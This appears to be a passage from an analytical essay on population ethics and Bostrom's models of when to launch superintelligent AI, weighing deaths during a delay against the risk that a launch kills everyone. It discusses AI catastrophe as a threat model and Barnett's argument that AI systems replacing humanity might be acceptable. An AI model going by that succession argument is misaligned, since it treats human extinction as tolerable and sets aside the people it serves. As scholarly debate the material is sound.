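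American figures support the claim that today's 80-year-olds will have the shortest lives only if medicine makes considerable progress. At 2024 death rates, a newborn can expect to live to 79, a 60-year-old to nearly 84 and an 80-year-old to about 89, because older people have already survived the risks of earlier ages. For the claim to hold, today's newborns would have to live past 89 on average, ten years longer than those rates imply. Recent progress has been slow, partly because of the pandemic. Arias and colleagues report that life expectancy for white Americans was only 0.1 years higher in 2024 than in 2019. Other rich countries may do better, but without large gains, prioritising people with the shortest total lives gives extra weight to the young and favours waiting.

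The full cup view holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but that living much longer adds little. On this view, Ruth lost almost nothing, and success with AI is worth less, although it could still improve the years before 70. A young person, by contrast, could lose decades in a catastrophe.

Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over chose between another year in their present state and a shorter time in excellent health. Over two-thirds would give up no more than a month. People asked to answer on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients valued the time. These patients were already in poor health, so the study is good evidence against the idea that years after 80 are worth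 little to those who live them.

The study does not answer the fair innings view, which is about fairness. Bostrom cites the bioethicist John Harris (1985) and the health economist Alan Williams (1997) on it. On this view, people who die before reaching a normal age miss their fair share of life, so healthcare should give priority to those who would otherwise die young. Ruth's extra years might be worth a great deal to her, but a 27-year-old would have a stronger claim to care. Bostrom notes that if it became normal to live to 500, the fair share would presumably rise too. But nobody will have lived that long when governments decide how fast to develop AI, so for now the view favours waiting.

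The case for speed is stronger for young people who are seriously ill. A 30-year-old with a fatal disease has lived fewer years than most adults and has few left. Unless a cure arrives, her life will be short in total and end well before 70. She is badly off on all four rankings and on the fair innings view, and a delay of even a year could mean she dies before there is a cure.

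## Which views of value count the deaths as a loss

Someone who dies just before a cure for ageing arrives may lose centuries of life. The world may lose less, because another person who would not otherwise have existed may be born and live those centuries instead. Philosophers disagree about whether a new life can make up for a death.

### Ten places

Suppose a world lasts 1,000 years and has room for only ten people at a time, and every year is equally good for whoever lives it. Ten people are born at the start. If superintelligent AI arrives immediately and stops ageing, those ten live for all 1,000 years. If it arrives 80 years later, they all die at 80, and ten others take their places and live the remaining 920 years.

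If AI arrives at once, ten people live 1,000 years each. If it is delayed, those ten live 80 years each and ten others live 920 years each. The total is 10,000 years of life either way, but with the delay the first ten each lose 920 years, or 9,200 years between them.

On the total view, the delay causes no overall loss, because the second ten gain exactly the years that the first ten lose, and a total utilitarian has no reason to care who lives them.

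Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, discusses a larger version of this choice. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years and another five billion then replace them. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years. Total well-being is the same in both, but he says many people would rather extend the existing lives, and he tests theories that might justify this preference.

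One candidate is the average view, which ranks outcomes by average well-being per person. If we average over whole lives, this view counts the deaths as a loss, because the average life lasts 1,000 years with AI at once and 500 with the delay. If we average over the people alive at each moment instead, the histories tie again, because there are always ten people and they are always equally well off. Arrhenius sets the average view aside because it can favour adding very bad lives to a population if the existing lives are even worse.

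Without the limit on numbers, the second ten would be born in year 80 in either history and live alongside any of the first ten who are still alive. AI at once would then produce 19,200 years of life, while the delay would still produce 10,000. Nobody replaces the dead, so the total view also counts as a loss the 9,200 more years they would have lived.

The share lost is tiny, as it is with any short delay before a long future. If the world went on for a billion years with only ten people alive at a time, 9,200 years of life would be about a millionth of the total.

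### Counting only some people

Person-affecting views give a different answer, but they differ about which people count.

Presentists count only people who are alive when the choice is made. For them, getting AI immediately is worth 10,000 years of life and delaying it is worth only 800, so the delay loses all 9,200 years that the first ten people forfeit. The lives of the second ten people add nothing, however good they are.

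Necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever we choose. That includes the first ten people, who exist whether AI comes early or late, but not the second ten, who exist only if it comes late. So necessitarians also find a loss of 9,200 years.

Presentists and necessitarians can disagree about how long a delay should be. Suppose AI will arrive in either year 80 or year 160, and the same second ten people will be born in year 80 in both cases. The first ten die at 80 either way, so a presentist choosing in year 0 is indifferent between the two dates. A necessitarian prefers year 80, because the second ten would then live for 920 years instead of 80.

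Oddly, presentism's verdict changes with the date. By year 100 of the delayed history the first ten are dead, and a presentist looking back has no reason to regret the delay that deprived them of so much. Parfit (2017) argues in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that the value of an outcome cannot change in this way. In one of his examples, Jack will live to either 70 or 71. If he lives to 70, Jane will later exist and live to 80. If he lives to 71, Sally will exist instead and live to 60.

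Before any of them is born, it seems clearly better that Jack live one year less and the woman live 20 years more. But when Jack is 70 and about to die, we may feel that we ought to save him. Parfit accepts that this may be right, though he compares it to saving our own children before a larger number of strangers' children, which we ought to do even though it doesn't make things go best. A presentist who accepts this distinction can still object to a delay on behalf of people alive now, but cannot claim that the history with the delay is worse.

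### Why a delay changes who is born

The comparison between year 80 and year 160 assumed that the same second ten would be born either way, which is very unlikely. Parfit calls the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem.

He introduces it with a woman called Clare. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that kills at 40 but causes no trouble before then. If she waits two months, she will conceive a healthy child who lives to 80. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now wouldn't be worse for the child who dies at 40, because that child's life would be worth living and, if Clare had waited, she would have had a different child. If an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, Clare doesn't make things worse by conceiving now.

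Large policies also affect who is born, and on a much wider scale. Most people would never have existed if their parents had lived even slightly differently before conceiving them. Slowing AI would change which jobs people take, where they live, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit points out that such effects spread through a population without fading, so slowing AI would eventually lead to a quite different set of people than not slowing it.

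If moving AI from year 80 to year 160 also changes who is born in year 80, the ten people who die at 80 under the later date are not the same people as the ten who would have lived for 920 years under the earlier one. The later date then makes nobody worse off, so the necessitarian has no more reason to object to it than the presentist had. Few people conceived long after a decision about AI would exist either way, so necessitarians count almost the same people as presentists do.

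The problem also affects the case for speed. Suppose a rushed launch left humanity poor and badly governed for thousands of years, but with lives still just worth living. Hardly anyone born more than a few generations later could say the rush had harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. If we count only harm to particular people, the rush is bad mainly for those alive at the time.

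Parfit thinks results like this are clearly false and give decisive reasons to reject such narrow principles. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that some of these choices make things go much worse, but thinks an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody. He admits that this is hard to believe when an energy policy would slightly raise living standards now but kill tens of thousands of people 500 years later.

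### Whether creating someone can benefit them

Parfit's own solution is a wide person-affecting view, which keeps the idea that value is value *for* people but allows that creating people can benefit them. On this view, one outcome is worse than another in at least one way if it benefits people less, even if the people in the two outcomes are different. So Clare should wait, because a life of 80 years would benefit one child more than a life of 40 years would benefit the other.

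The usual objection to the claim that being created can benefit someone is that a benefit must make a person better off than they would otherwise have been. If a person had never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was worse, so existing can't be better for them. Parfit replies with the case of Sam, who would suffer for 50 years. Creating Sam would plainly be bad for him, even though there would be no Sam to be better off if he were never created. Parfit argues that if a terrible life can be bad for the person created, a happy life can be good for them.

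Some philosophers accept that we have reason not to create terrible lives but deny that we have reason to create happy ones. This view is attractive because hardly anyone feels guilty about the happy children they didn't have. Parfit answers that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but that the difference is only one of degree.

If the second ten benefit from being created, their 9,200 years weigh against the 9,200 that the first ten forfeit. The histories are then equally good if only the total benefit matters, as they are on the total view. But Parfit thinks how much each person benefits also matters. He compares a world in which Tom and Dick each live to 40 with one in which Tom lives to 80 and Dick never exists. Both contain 80 years of life, but he thinks the second is better because it gives one person a longer life. By this reasoning, AI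 at once is better because each of the first ten lives longer than anyone does in the delayed history, though Parfit does not say how much better.

A "Two-Tier View" also counts the deaths as a loss, because it gives the benefit of existing some weight, but less than an ordinary benefit to someone who exists anyway. If the benefit of existing gets half weight, the second ten's lives make up for half of the 9,200 lost years, leaving a loss of 4,600.

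Parfit rejects this compromise because it can rank outcomes in a circle. Three outcomes illustrate the problem, each with two people in existence, one living to 60 and the other to 80.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Suppose that, of three possible outcomes, B is better than A for Tom, C is better than B for Harry, and A is better than C for Dick. If gains to people who exist in both outcomes count for more than the gains from creating someone, the ranking goes in a circle: B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Parfit thinks the three are equally good. I find no such circle in the ten-places world, because an earlier arrival there is always better for whoever is alive in both histories. But the circle among the three outcomes still weakens the theory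 behind the verdict.

### Longer lives or new lives

If the later years of a long life are worth less than the early ones, the total view favours the delay. In 1991 the philosopher Peter Singer imagined a pill that raises the average lifespan from 75 years to 150. According to Russell Blackford's 2009 summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, people spend the added years in the health of today's sixty- and seventy-year-olds. Life loses some of its freshness, and they are still happy but a little less so. Because resources are limited, half as many people can be born. Singer concluded that scientists should not develop the pill.

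Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* reproduces part of the arithmetic as Blackford presents it. A billion people who live for 150 years at an average of 4.5 units of happiness a year would have 675 billion units in total. Two billion people who live ordinary 75-year lives at an average of 5 units a year would have 750 billion.

The same thing happens in the ten-places world if, say, each year after a person's hundredth counts for half. AI at once is then worth 5,500 full years and the delay 5,900, so the deaths of the first ten make the world better. Gregory Lewis argues more generally, in *How much life does a man need?*, that where the supply of lifespan is finite, extra years add more value as new lives than as additions to lives already worth living.

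Much depends on whether later years are worse than earlier ones. In *Double your life span* (2007), Blackford reports that Mark Walker replied by citing studies in which happiness is lowest around the late thirties or early forties and then rises, despite worsening health. If superintelligence also restored youthful health, the only remaining reason to think later years worse would be that life loses its freshness.

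Blackford accepts all of Singer's facts but objects to his argument. Everyone who takes the pill is better off than they would have been without it, so there is nobody to feel sorry for. He thinks a benevolent person would want whatever lives there are to go well, and would not try to produce the largest possible sum of happiness. His argument is persuasive about the people who take the pill, but someone who thinks existing can be a benefit will say it leaves out the people who are never born.

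Singer later gave a reason for the opposite view. In a 2012 column for The Moscow Times, he wrote that people who are born know what they lose by dying, while those who never exist cannot know what they are missing. This reason is weak as it stands, because a newborn doesn't know what she would lose by dying either.

Arrhenius examines two more careful attempts to justify longer lives. In critical-level utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome defends, each life adds its well-being minus a fixed amount, the critical level. The delayed history contains 20 lives, so the critical level is subtracted 20 times instead of ten. If the critical level equals 50 good years, the delay is worse by 500 good years.

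That is a small part of what the first ten lose, and it has nothing to do with their deaths, since it would be the same if the two histories had no people in common. Broome is unsure that another 100 years for a 100-year-old would be better than a new life of 100 years, but the theory does not allow for that doubt. The theory also implies that adding enough people with decent lives just below the critical level is worse than adding some people whose lives are full of suffering, which is why Arrhenius rejects it.

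He finds another idea, which he calls comparativism, more promising, and credits it to conversations with Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, among others. On this view, an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been, and nobody is worse off for never existing. An outcome's score is everyone's total well-being minus an amount for this harm. If each lost year counts as one year of harm, the delayed history scores 10,000 minus 9,200, or 800. If each counts as a tenth of a year, it scores 9,080.

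Comparativism fits the common reaction to the ten places well, because it gives the second ten's lives full value and still counts the deaths as a loss. But it also implies that enough new people can outweigh any harm. In Arrhenius's example, ten people with a well-being of 10 each make a total of 100. If each drops to 1, their total well-being of 10 minus the harm of 90 is −80. Adding 200 new people at 1 each raises the total to 120, so comparativism ranks the outcome with the shortened lives as better.

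One could avoid this by never letting new lives make up for harm. But then a pinprick to one existing person would outweigh any improvement in the lives of vast numbers of future people. Arrhenius finds no acceptable position between these extremes, though a moderate weight for harm seems easier to accept than either.

### Speed for the sake of people alive now

Part of *Astronomical Waste* is about person-affecting utilitarians, who don't count the loss of people who are never born. Bostrom says that what they should do depends on whether anyone now alive could live to enjoy the settlement of space.

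On a person-affecting view, if nobody already alive could survive to enjoy the far future, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He puts this loss in the same broad range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important, but it wouldn't take priority over everything else as it does on the total view.

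But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. Survivors might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. A 1% chance of a billion years averages out to ten million years, compared with the 40 that extinction would otherwise take. So people alive now could lose far more than their ordinary lifespans in a catastrophe, and they would lose the same future if they died of old age.

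Bostrom thinks a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety, because on that view the people alive today must survive, while for a total utilitarian it is enough that somebody survives to settle space.

The argument relies on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and on that benefit continuing to grow as life gets longer. Bostrom notes that happiness doesn't keep growing like this with wealth, since Bill Gates is not vastly happier than people with far less money. He suggests that new technology might turn resources into well-being much more effectively, but this is a guess. If a billion years were worth only a hundred times as much as an ordinary remaining lifetime, a 1% chance of them would just double what people have to lose.

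### If AI takes the places

AI systems could also fill the ten places. Suppose superintelligent AI arrives immediately and kills the ten people, and ten conscious AI systems then live for the next 1,000 years. If their lives are as good as human lives, this history also contains 10,000 years of well-being, and on the total view it is as good as the others.

In 2025, Matthew Barnett described the usual case for delay as applying the total-view reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* to AI. He replied that this reasoning works for an asteroid, which could end all complex life, but less clearly for AI, because an AI civilisation that replaced humanity could still spread through the galaxy and contain enormous value. Someone who counts all well-being equally shouldn't care which species experiences it, so he concluded that many advocates of delay are relying on a preference for the human species.

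Barnett says human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. But the harm he describes is to particular people, who also stand to gain from AI medicine, so he thinks their interests favour speed unless the risk of extinction is high. He accepts that a utilitarian could favour delay on the grounds that AI systems would not be conscious, would suffer, or would pursue worse goals, but says that advocates of delay seldom offer evidence for any of these.

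Barnett's critics answered that the claim that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one is strong and needs evidence. He replied that an AI civilisation might be worth much less, but it might also be worth much more.

By the earlier break-even, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in a billion. If a civilisation of AI successors would be worth 99% as much as a human one, a catastrophe loses only 1% of the future's value, and the break-even rises to one part in ten million, which is still tiny. Barnett's argument therefore overturns the case for delay only if AI successors would be worth, on average, almost exactly as much as humans or more. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much would meet that condition. But such a person also has a good reason to wait and find out whether AI systems are conscious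 before the choice becomes irreversible.

Another objection was that children inherit their parents' genes and culture and so care about much the same things, while AI systems might care about very different ones. Barnett answered that people will shape AI systems through training data and methods, and that an impartial utilitarian shouldn't judge the future by how closely it matches present human tastes anyway.

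A critic who shares the person-affecting starting point compared humanity to a couple deciding between a baby and a robot. Neither would be harmed by never existing, but the couple want the baby, and that is reason enough to choose it. In the same way, extinction would be bad because people now alive want humanity to continue. Barnett thinks this wish is weaker than people's wish to survive, since they save so little for distant generations. The critic fairly replied that people save little because they don't expect their savings to affect whether humanity survives.

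The dispute was also about how much a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Barnett supposed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk, and that AI medicine could have prevented every death in those ten years. The pause would then lower each person's risk by one percentage point, while about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, died before the medicine arrived. His opponent agreed that a pause would do more harm than good if it cut the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives counted for nothing, but expected a notably larger cut. Leaving future lives aside, then, they disagreed about the size of the cut and not about ethics.

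### The verdicts compared

The table shows how each view judges the 80-year delay when there are only ten places, and whether it treats extinction as a loss of the lives that people born later would have had. If there is room for everyone, every view in the table counts the deaths as a loss.

| View | The 80-year delay with ten places | Does extinction also lose future people's lives? |
|---|---|---|
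| Total | No loss | Yes |
| Total, if later years are worth less | A gain | Yes |
| Average, over whole lives | A loss, as the average life falls from 1,000 years to 500 | Only if their lives would raise the average |
| Critical-level | A loss of ten times the critical level | Yes, for lives above the critical level |
| Presentist | A loss of 9,200 years | No |
| Necessitarian | A loss of 9,200 years | No |
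| Comparativism | A loss that depends on the weight given to harm | Yes |
| Two-Tier | A loss of 4,600 years if new lives get half weight | Yes, at reduced weight |
| Wide person-affecting, total benefit only | No loss | Yes |
| Wide person-affecting, Parfit's version | A loss of no fixed size | Yes |

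## Models that weigh the deaths of waiting against the risk of catastrophe

Someone who counts the deaths during a delay as a loss still has to decide how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking to prevent them. Bostrom tries to answer this for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, and thinks the comparison some writers make with Russian roulette is misleading because people are not safe without superintelligence either. In his example, a patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months without an operation, and his daily risk of a fatal heart attack slowly rises. He could die during surgery, but if it works he will have many more years in better health.

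Whether a patient should have an operation, and when, depends on how much he values later years, how much risk he can tolerate and whether a better surgeon is likely to turn up. Bostrom's models quantify the same considerations for superintelligent AI. They treat its launch as a single moment when people deploy it, after which it either succeeds or kills everyone, though Bostrom accepts that in reality there may be no such moment.

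### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, people launch superintelligence either at once or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of 73 and rounding. After a successful launch, people have 1,400 years left. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

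If success adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left, the limit falls to 33%. It rises if life after the launch is also better. The general rule is that launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and *m*₁ is that chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying lives for 1/*m* years on average, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400.

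| Years left after success | Limit if life is equally good | Limit if twice as good | Limit if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These limits assume that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter on Bostrom's paper on LessWrong asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires did. The average person's remaining life would then rise by less than five hours. If one person in ten got 1,400 more years and everyone else got 40, the 97% limit would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred got 1,400, it would fall to 25%.

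The model also omits outcomes worse than death. Another commenter thought that a near miss could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If failure were as bad for people as 1,400 good years would be good, the highest acceptable risk would be just under 49%. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. People could then accept an even higher chance of building one, perhaps up to 100% on his assumptions.

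### Choosing the date

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety work. This is like the patient waiting for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying before one arrives. Bostrom's second model finds the launch date that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy. It uses these quantities:

- *t* is the number of years until the launch.
- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5% a year.
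- *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year gives *r* = 0.105.
- *P* is the risk at the time of the launch, *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*).

In this model, each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by the same fraction, so each year removes less risk than the one before. McAleese instead assumed that the risk falls by the same number of percentage points each year.

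A person alive today has a chance of e^(−*m*₀*t*) of living until the launch. Before it, they live for (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ years on average. If they reach it and it succeeds, they live for another 1/*m*₁ years. Their life expectancy is therefore

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P) / m₁

To find the best date, suppose the launch is about to happen and people consider waiting slightly longer. At a yearly rate, waiting does three things for the average person still alive:

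- They get one more year of ordinary life.
- The risk falls by *rP*, which is worth *rP* / *m*₁ years.
- They have a chance *m*₀ of dying first and missing a launch worth (1 − *P*) / *m*₁ years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ gives the condition

m₁ + rP > m₀(1 − P)

The risk *P* falls as time passes, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The best date comes when they are equal, which happens when *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). Replacing *P* with *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*) and solving for the time gives Bostrom's formula:

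t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6%, which takes about eight months.

In this case, the best wait is eight months, but waiting makes very little difference. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting eight months adds less than one year. Waiting five years would reduce life expectancy by about 26 years, or 2%. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore shift the best launch date considerably, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

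In Bostrom's model, the best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the risk today is 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting gains too little. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 50% a year it is 3.9 years, because most of the safety work is soon done. A commenter recalculated Bostrom's table and found that one entry is wrong. For a risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, the wait should be about 31 years, not 14.

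Some commenters complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary. One thought that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but it has little effect on the best launch date. With a million years, the eight-month wait in the example becomes about five months. The change is small because a longer future increases both the loss from dying before the launch and the loss from dying in a failed one.

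### How many people die while waiting

The death rate affects the best date far more. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because people have about 40 years left on average. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, so the model starts with a death rate more than three times the real one.

Both numbers can be right, because people's chance of dying rises with age. Few people alive today will die next year, and most will die decades from now. A constant hazard of 2.5% a year gives the correct average of 40 years of remaining life but puts too many of the deaths early. In the model, about 22% of people alive today would die in the first ten years, compared with Barnett's figure of 8.3% for a ten-year pause.

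This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never, which depends only on the average number of years left. It matters a great deal for the date. If *h* is the hazard at any given moment, the condition for waiting becomes

m₁ + rP > h(1 − P)

How long to wait depends on how many people are about to die, not on how many years people have left on average. If the death rate is 1%, people in the example should wait 8.6 years instead of eight months, until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to 8%.

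A hazard of 1% is reasonable for a launch several years away, since the people alive today will be older by then. If the hazard rises steadily from 0.75% now to 1% in ten years, the best wait is about nine years. The table shows several of Bostrom's cases recalculated with his formula and a hazard of 1%.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at a 2.5% hazard | Best wait at a 1% hazard |
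|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 7.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 17.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.2 years |

The wait of 17.3 years is probably too long, because the hazard would pass 1% before then. Even at the lower hazard, an immediate launch is still best if the risk of catastrophe is 5% today and falls by 10% a year.

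This recalculation is not in Bostrom's paper, and his critics on LessWrong mostly attacked other assumptions. He does recognise the principle behind it. He says that old people should want an earlier launch than young people, and in another model he lets the death rate fall sharply before the launch, perhaps because of a treatment for ageing. In one scenario with a 50% risk, that lengthens the best wait from 1.3 years to 6.3. (Brain preservation could have a similar effect if it gave people who died a good chance of revival.)

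The same condition shows how much risk people of different ages should accept for their own sake. If the risk falls by 10% a year and people face American death rates, an 80-year-old does best to launch once the risk is below about 30%. For a 60-year-old the threshold is about 7%, and for a 27-year-old about 0.3%. The patient with a few months to live resembles the oldest people much more than humanity as a whole. The average person is more like someone with a disease that will probably kill them in about 40 years, who has time to wait for a better surgeon.

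### Impatience, better lives and caution

The models so far count a year of life in the year 3000 as much as a year now. Bostrom also tries discounting later years simply because they are later. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life that success would bring are worth only about 33 years, and the 40 years people can expect without it are worth about 18. That makes success less than twice as good as never launching, instead of 35 times as good, so people have less reason to risk a launch. In the example with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

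If life after the launch is also twice as good, each year of waiting is another year of worse life, and in the same example people should launch at once. But with 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait for the risk to fall if it starts above about 34%, however good life after a successful launch would be. A failed launch would lose that better life.

A higher discount rate can also lengthen or shorten the optimal wait. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and quality of life doesn't improve after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

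Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less the more they already have. He uses a standard economic formula in which each added year is worth a little less than the one before. In the example with discounting and better lives included, this raises the best wait from zero to 1.1 years.

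Even these cautious people take large risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

The lower death rate matters less once these factors are included. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after the launch, but without the allowance for caution, the best wait in the example is about 1.6 to 2.4 years for a hazard between 0.75% and 1%, and zero for Bostrom's hazard. The difference is much smaller than in the simple model because most of the reason to hurry here comes from impatience for a better life.

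### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have AGI, a system capable enough to launch. Until then they have to work with weaker systems and guess at what the final one will be like. Once it exists, they can test it directly, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He calls this speedup a safety windfall and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

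So he divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. In one scenario, Phase 1 takes five years, during which the risk falls by 5% a year. In Phase 2, the risk falls by 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for another year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

In this scenario, the best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and five years if it starts at 95%. If the risk starts very low, no pause is worthwhile.

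Bostrom also works out what people should do if they could shorten Phase 1. At a starting risk of either 20% or 50%, they should skip it and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than if they had neither hurried nor paused. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

The advice depends on the size of the windfall, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured. If researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker systems, time in Phase 1 is worth more than he allows. The high death rate he uses also strengthens the case for hurrying. Even if the windfall is real, somebody must be able to stop when launching is most tempting. One commenter compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom notes that the leading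 developer could use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, but that the lead is currently only months.

Pauses of a few months are close to what some companies are discussing. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, which is a little shorter than the first and most productive part of Phase 2, though the wait would cover only AI research.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers learn more by testing it. Decision-makers should then launch soon if the tests keep going well and wait longer if they don't, rather than fix a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because good results let people stop waiting sooner. Testing makes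 people better off in both cases, but only if decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result.

### When the gain is wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how long a planner who wants to maximise people's total well-being would run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner will accept a much greater total risk.

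Longer life matters so much because someone who already has plenty gains little from doubling their yearly spending but would gain a lot from more years of living that well. A 2024 post by Houlden on the Effective Altruism Forum explains Jones's model for readers who aren't economists and extends it by letting the economy grow without AI and letting people make AI safer, either by pausing or by investing in safety. Both additions make waiting more attractive than in a model where the only alternative to risky AI is stagnation.

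Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a planner would accept for faster growth. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) If AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With slightly more risk aversion, at a level Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is only 0.28%.

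The two limits differ so much because only one case puts a ceiling on well-being. With logarithmic utility, well-being keeps rising as people get richer. In the other case it can never pass a fixed maximum, and people are already close enough to it that even limitless wealth would add little. The planner won't risk everything people already have for that small gain.

The size of that part depends on how well off people are now. The limits in Growiec and Prettner's table match a calculation in which people consume about 47,000 times the level needed for bare survival, and so already have more than 99.5% of the maximum well-being. If people today instead consumed 50 times the survival level, the same calculation would give a limit of about 9%. That is still far below 45%, but it shows that 0.28% is more precise than the assumptions justify.

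Growiec and Prettner also ask how far away certain extinction would have to be to be acceptable in exchange for growth. The minimum is 196 years at the more cautious setting and 42 years with logarithmic utility.

Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% and Bostrom's 97% are compatible because they are based on different gains for different people. Growiec and Prettner's planner gains only faster growth in consumption, not cures or longer lives, and also loses the consumption of later generations if humanity goes extinct. Bostrom counts only people alive today, who could each gain more than a thousand years of life. Jones's result on mortality helps explain the gap because it shows that much larger risks are worth taking when the benefits include longer lives.

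### A small chance for everyone or certain death for most

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter on LessWrong thought this undermined the argument. Suppose a machine were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, using it is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the machine horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the launch, because it is certain to leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

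Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that the risk is acceptable. The simplest model ignores who gets the benefit and how quickly extra years lose their value, and he built the later models partly to include some of what it omits. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that letting technology progress is not, even if the results were the same. The machine would also leave a few people with everything and the rest with nothing, and people who care about equality may object to that even if everyone had the same chance.

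The first reply is right about the simplest model, but the same problem arises at lower risks. The commenter pointed out that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's timing model is when it is still 32%. In life expectancy, launching then is no better than launching a machine that is certain to kill almost a third of humanity.

The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is also weaker here than it sounds, because people who deploy a system they believe has a 32% chance of killing everyone are acting, not merely letting something happen. The point about equality is fair, but accepting it means preferring a gamble that might leave nobody alive to one that would certainly leave survivors.

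Growiec and Prettner argue that people may sensibly accept a risk to their own lives that they would not accept for humanity, because later births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. That reason doesn't count for someone who cares only about people alive today, which is why the two risks look the same in Bostrom's model.

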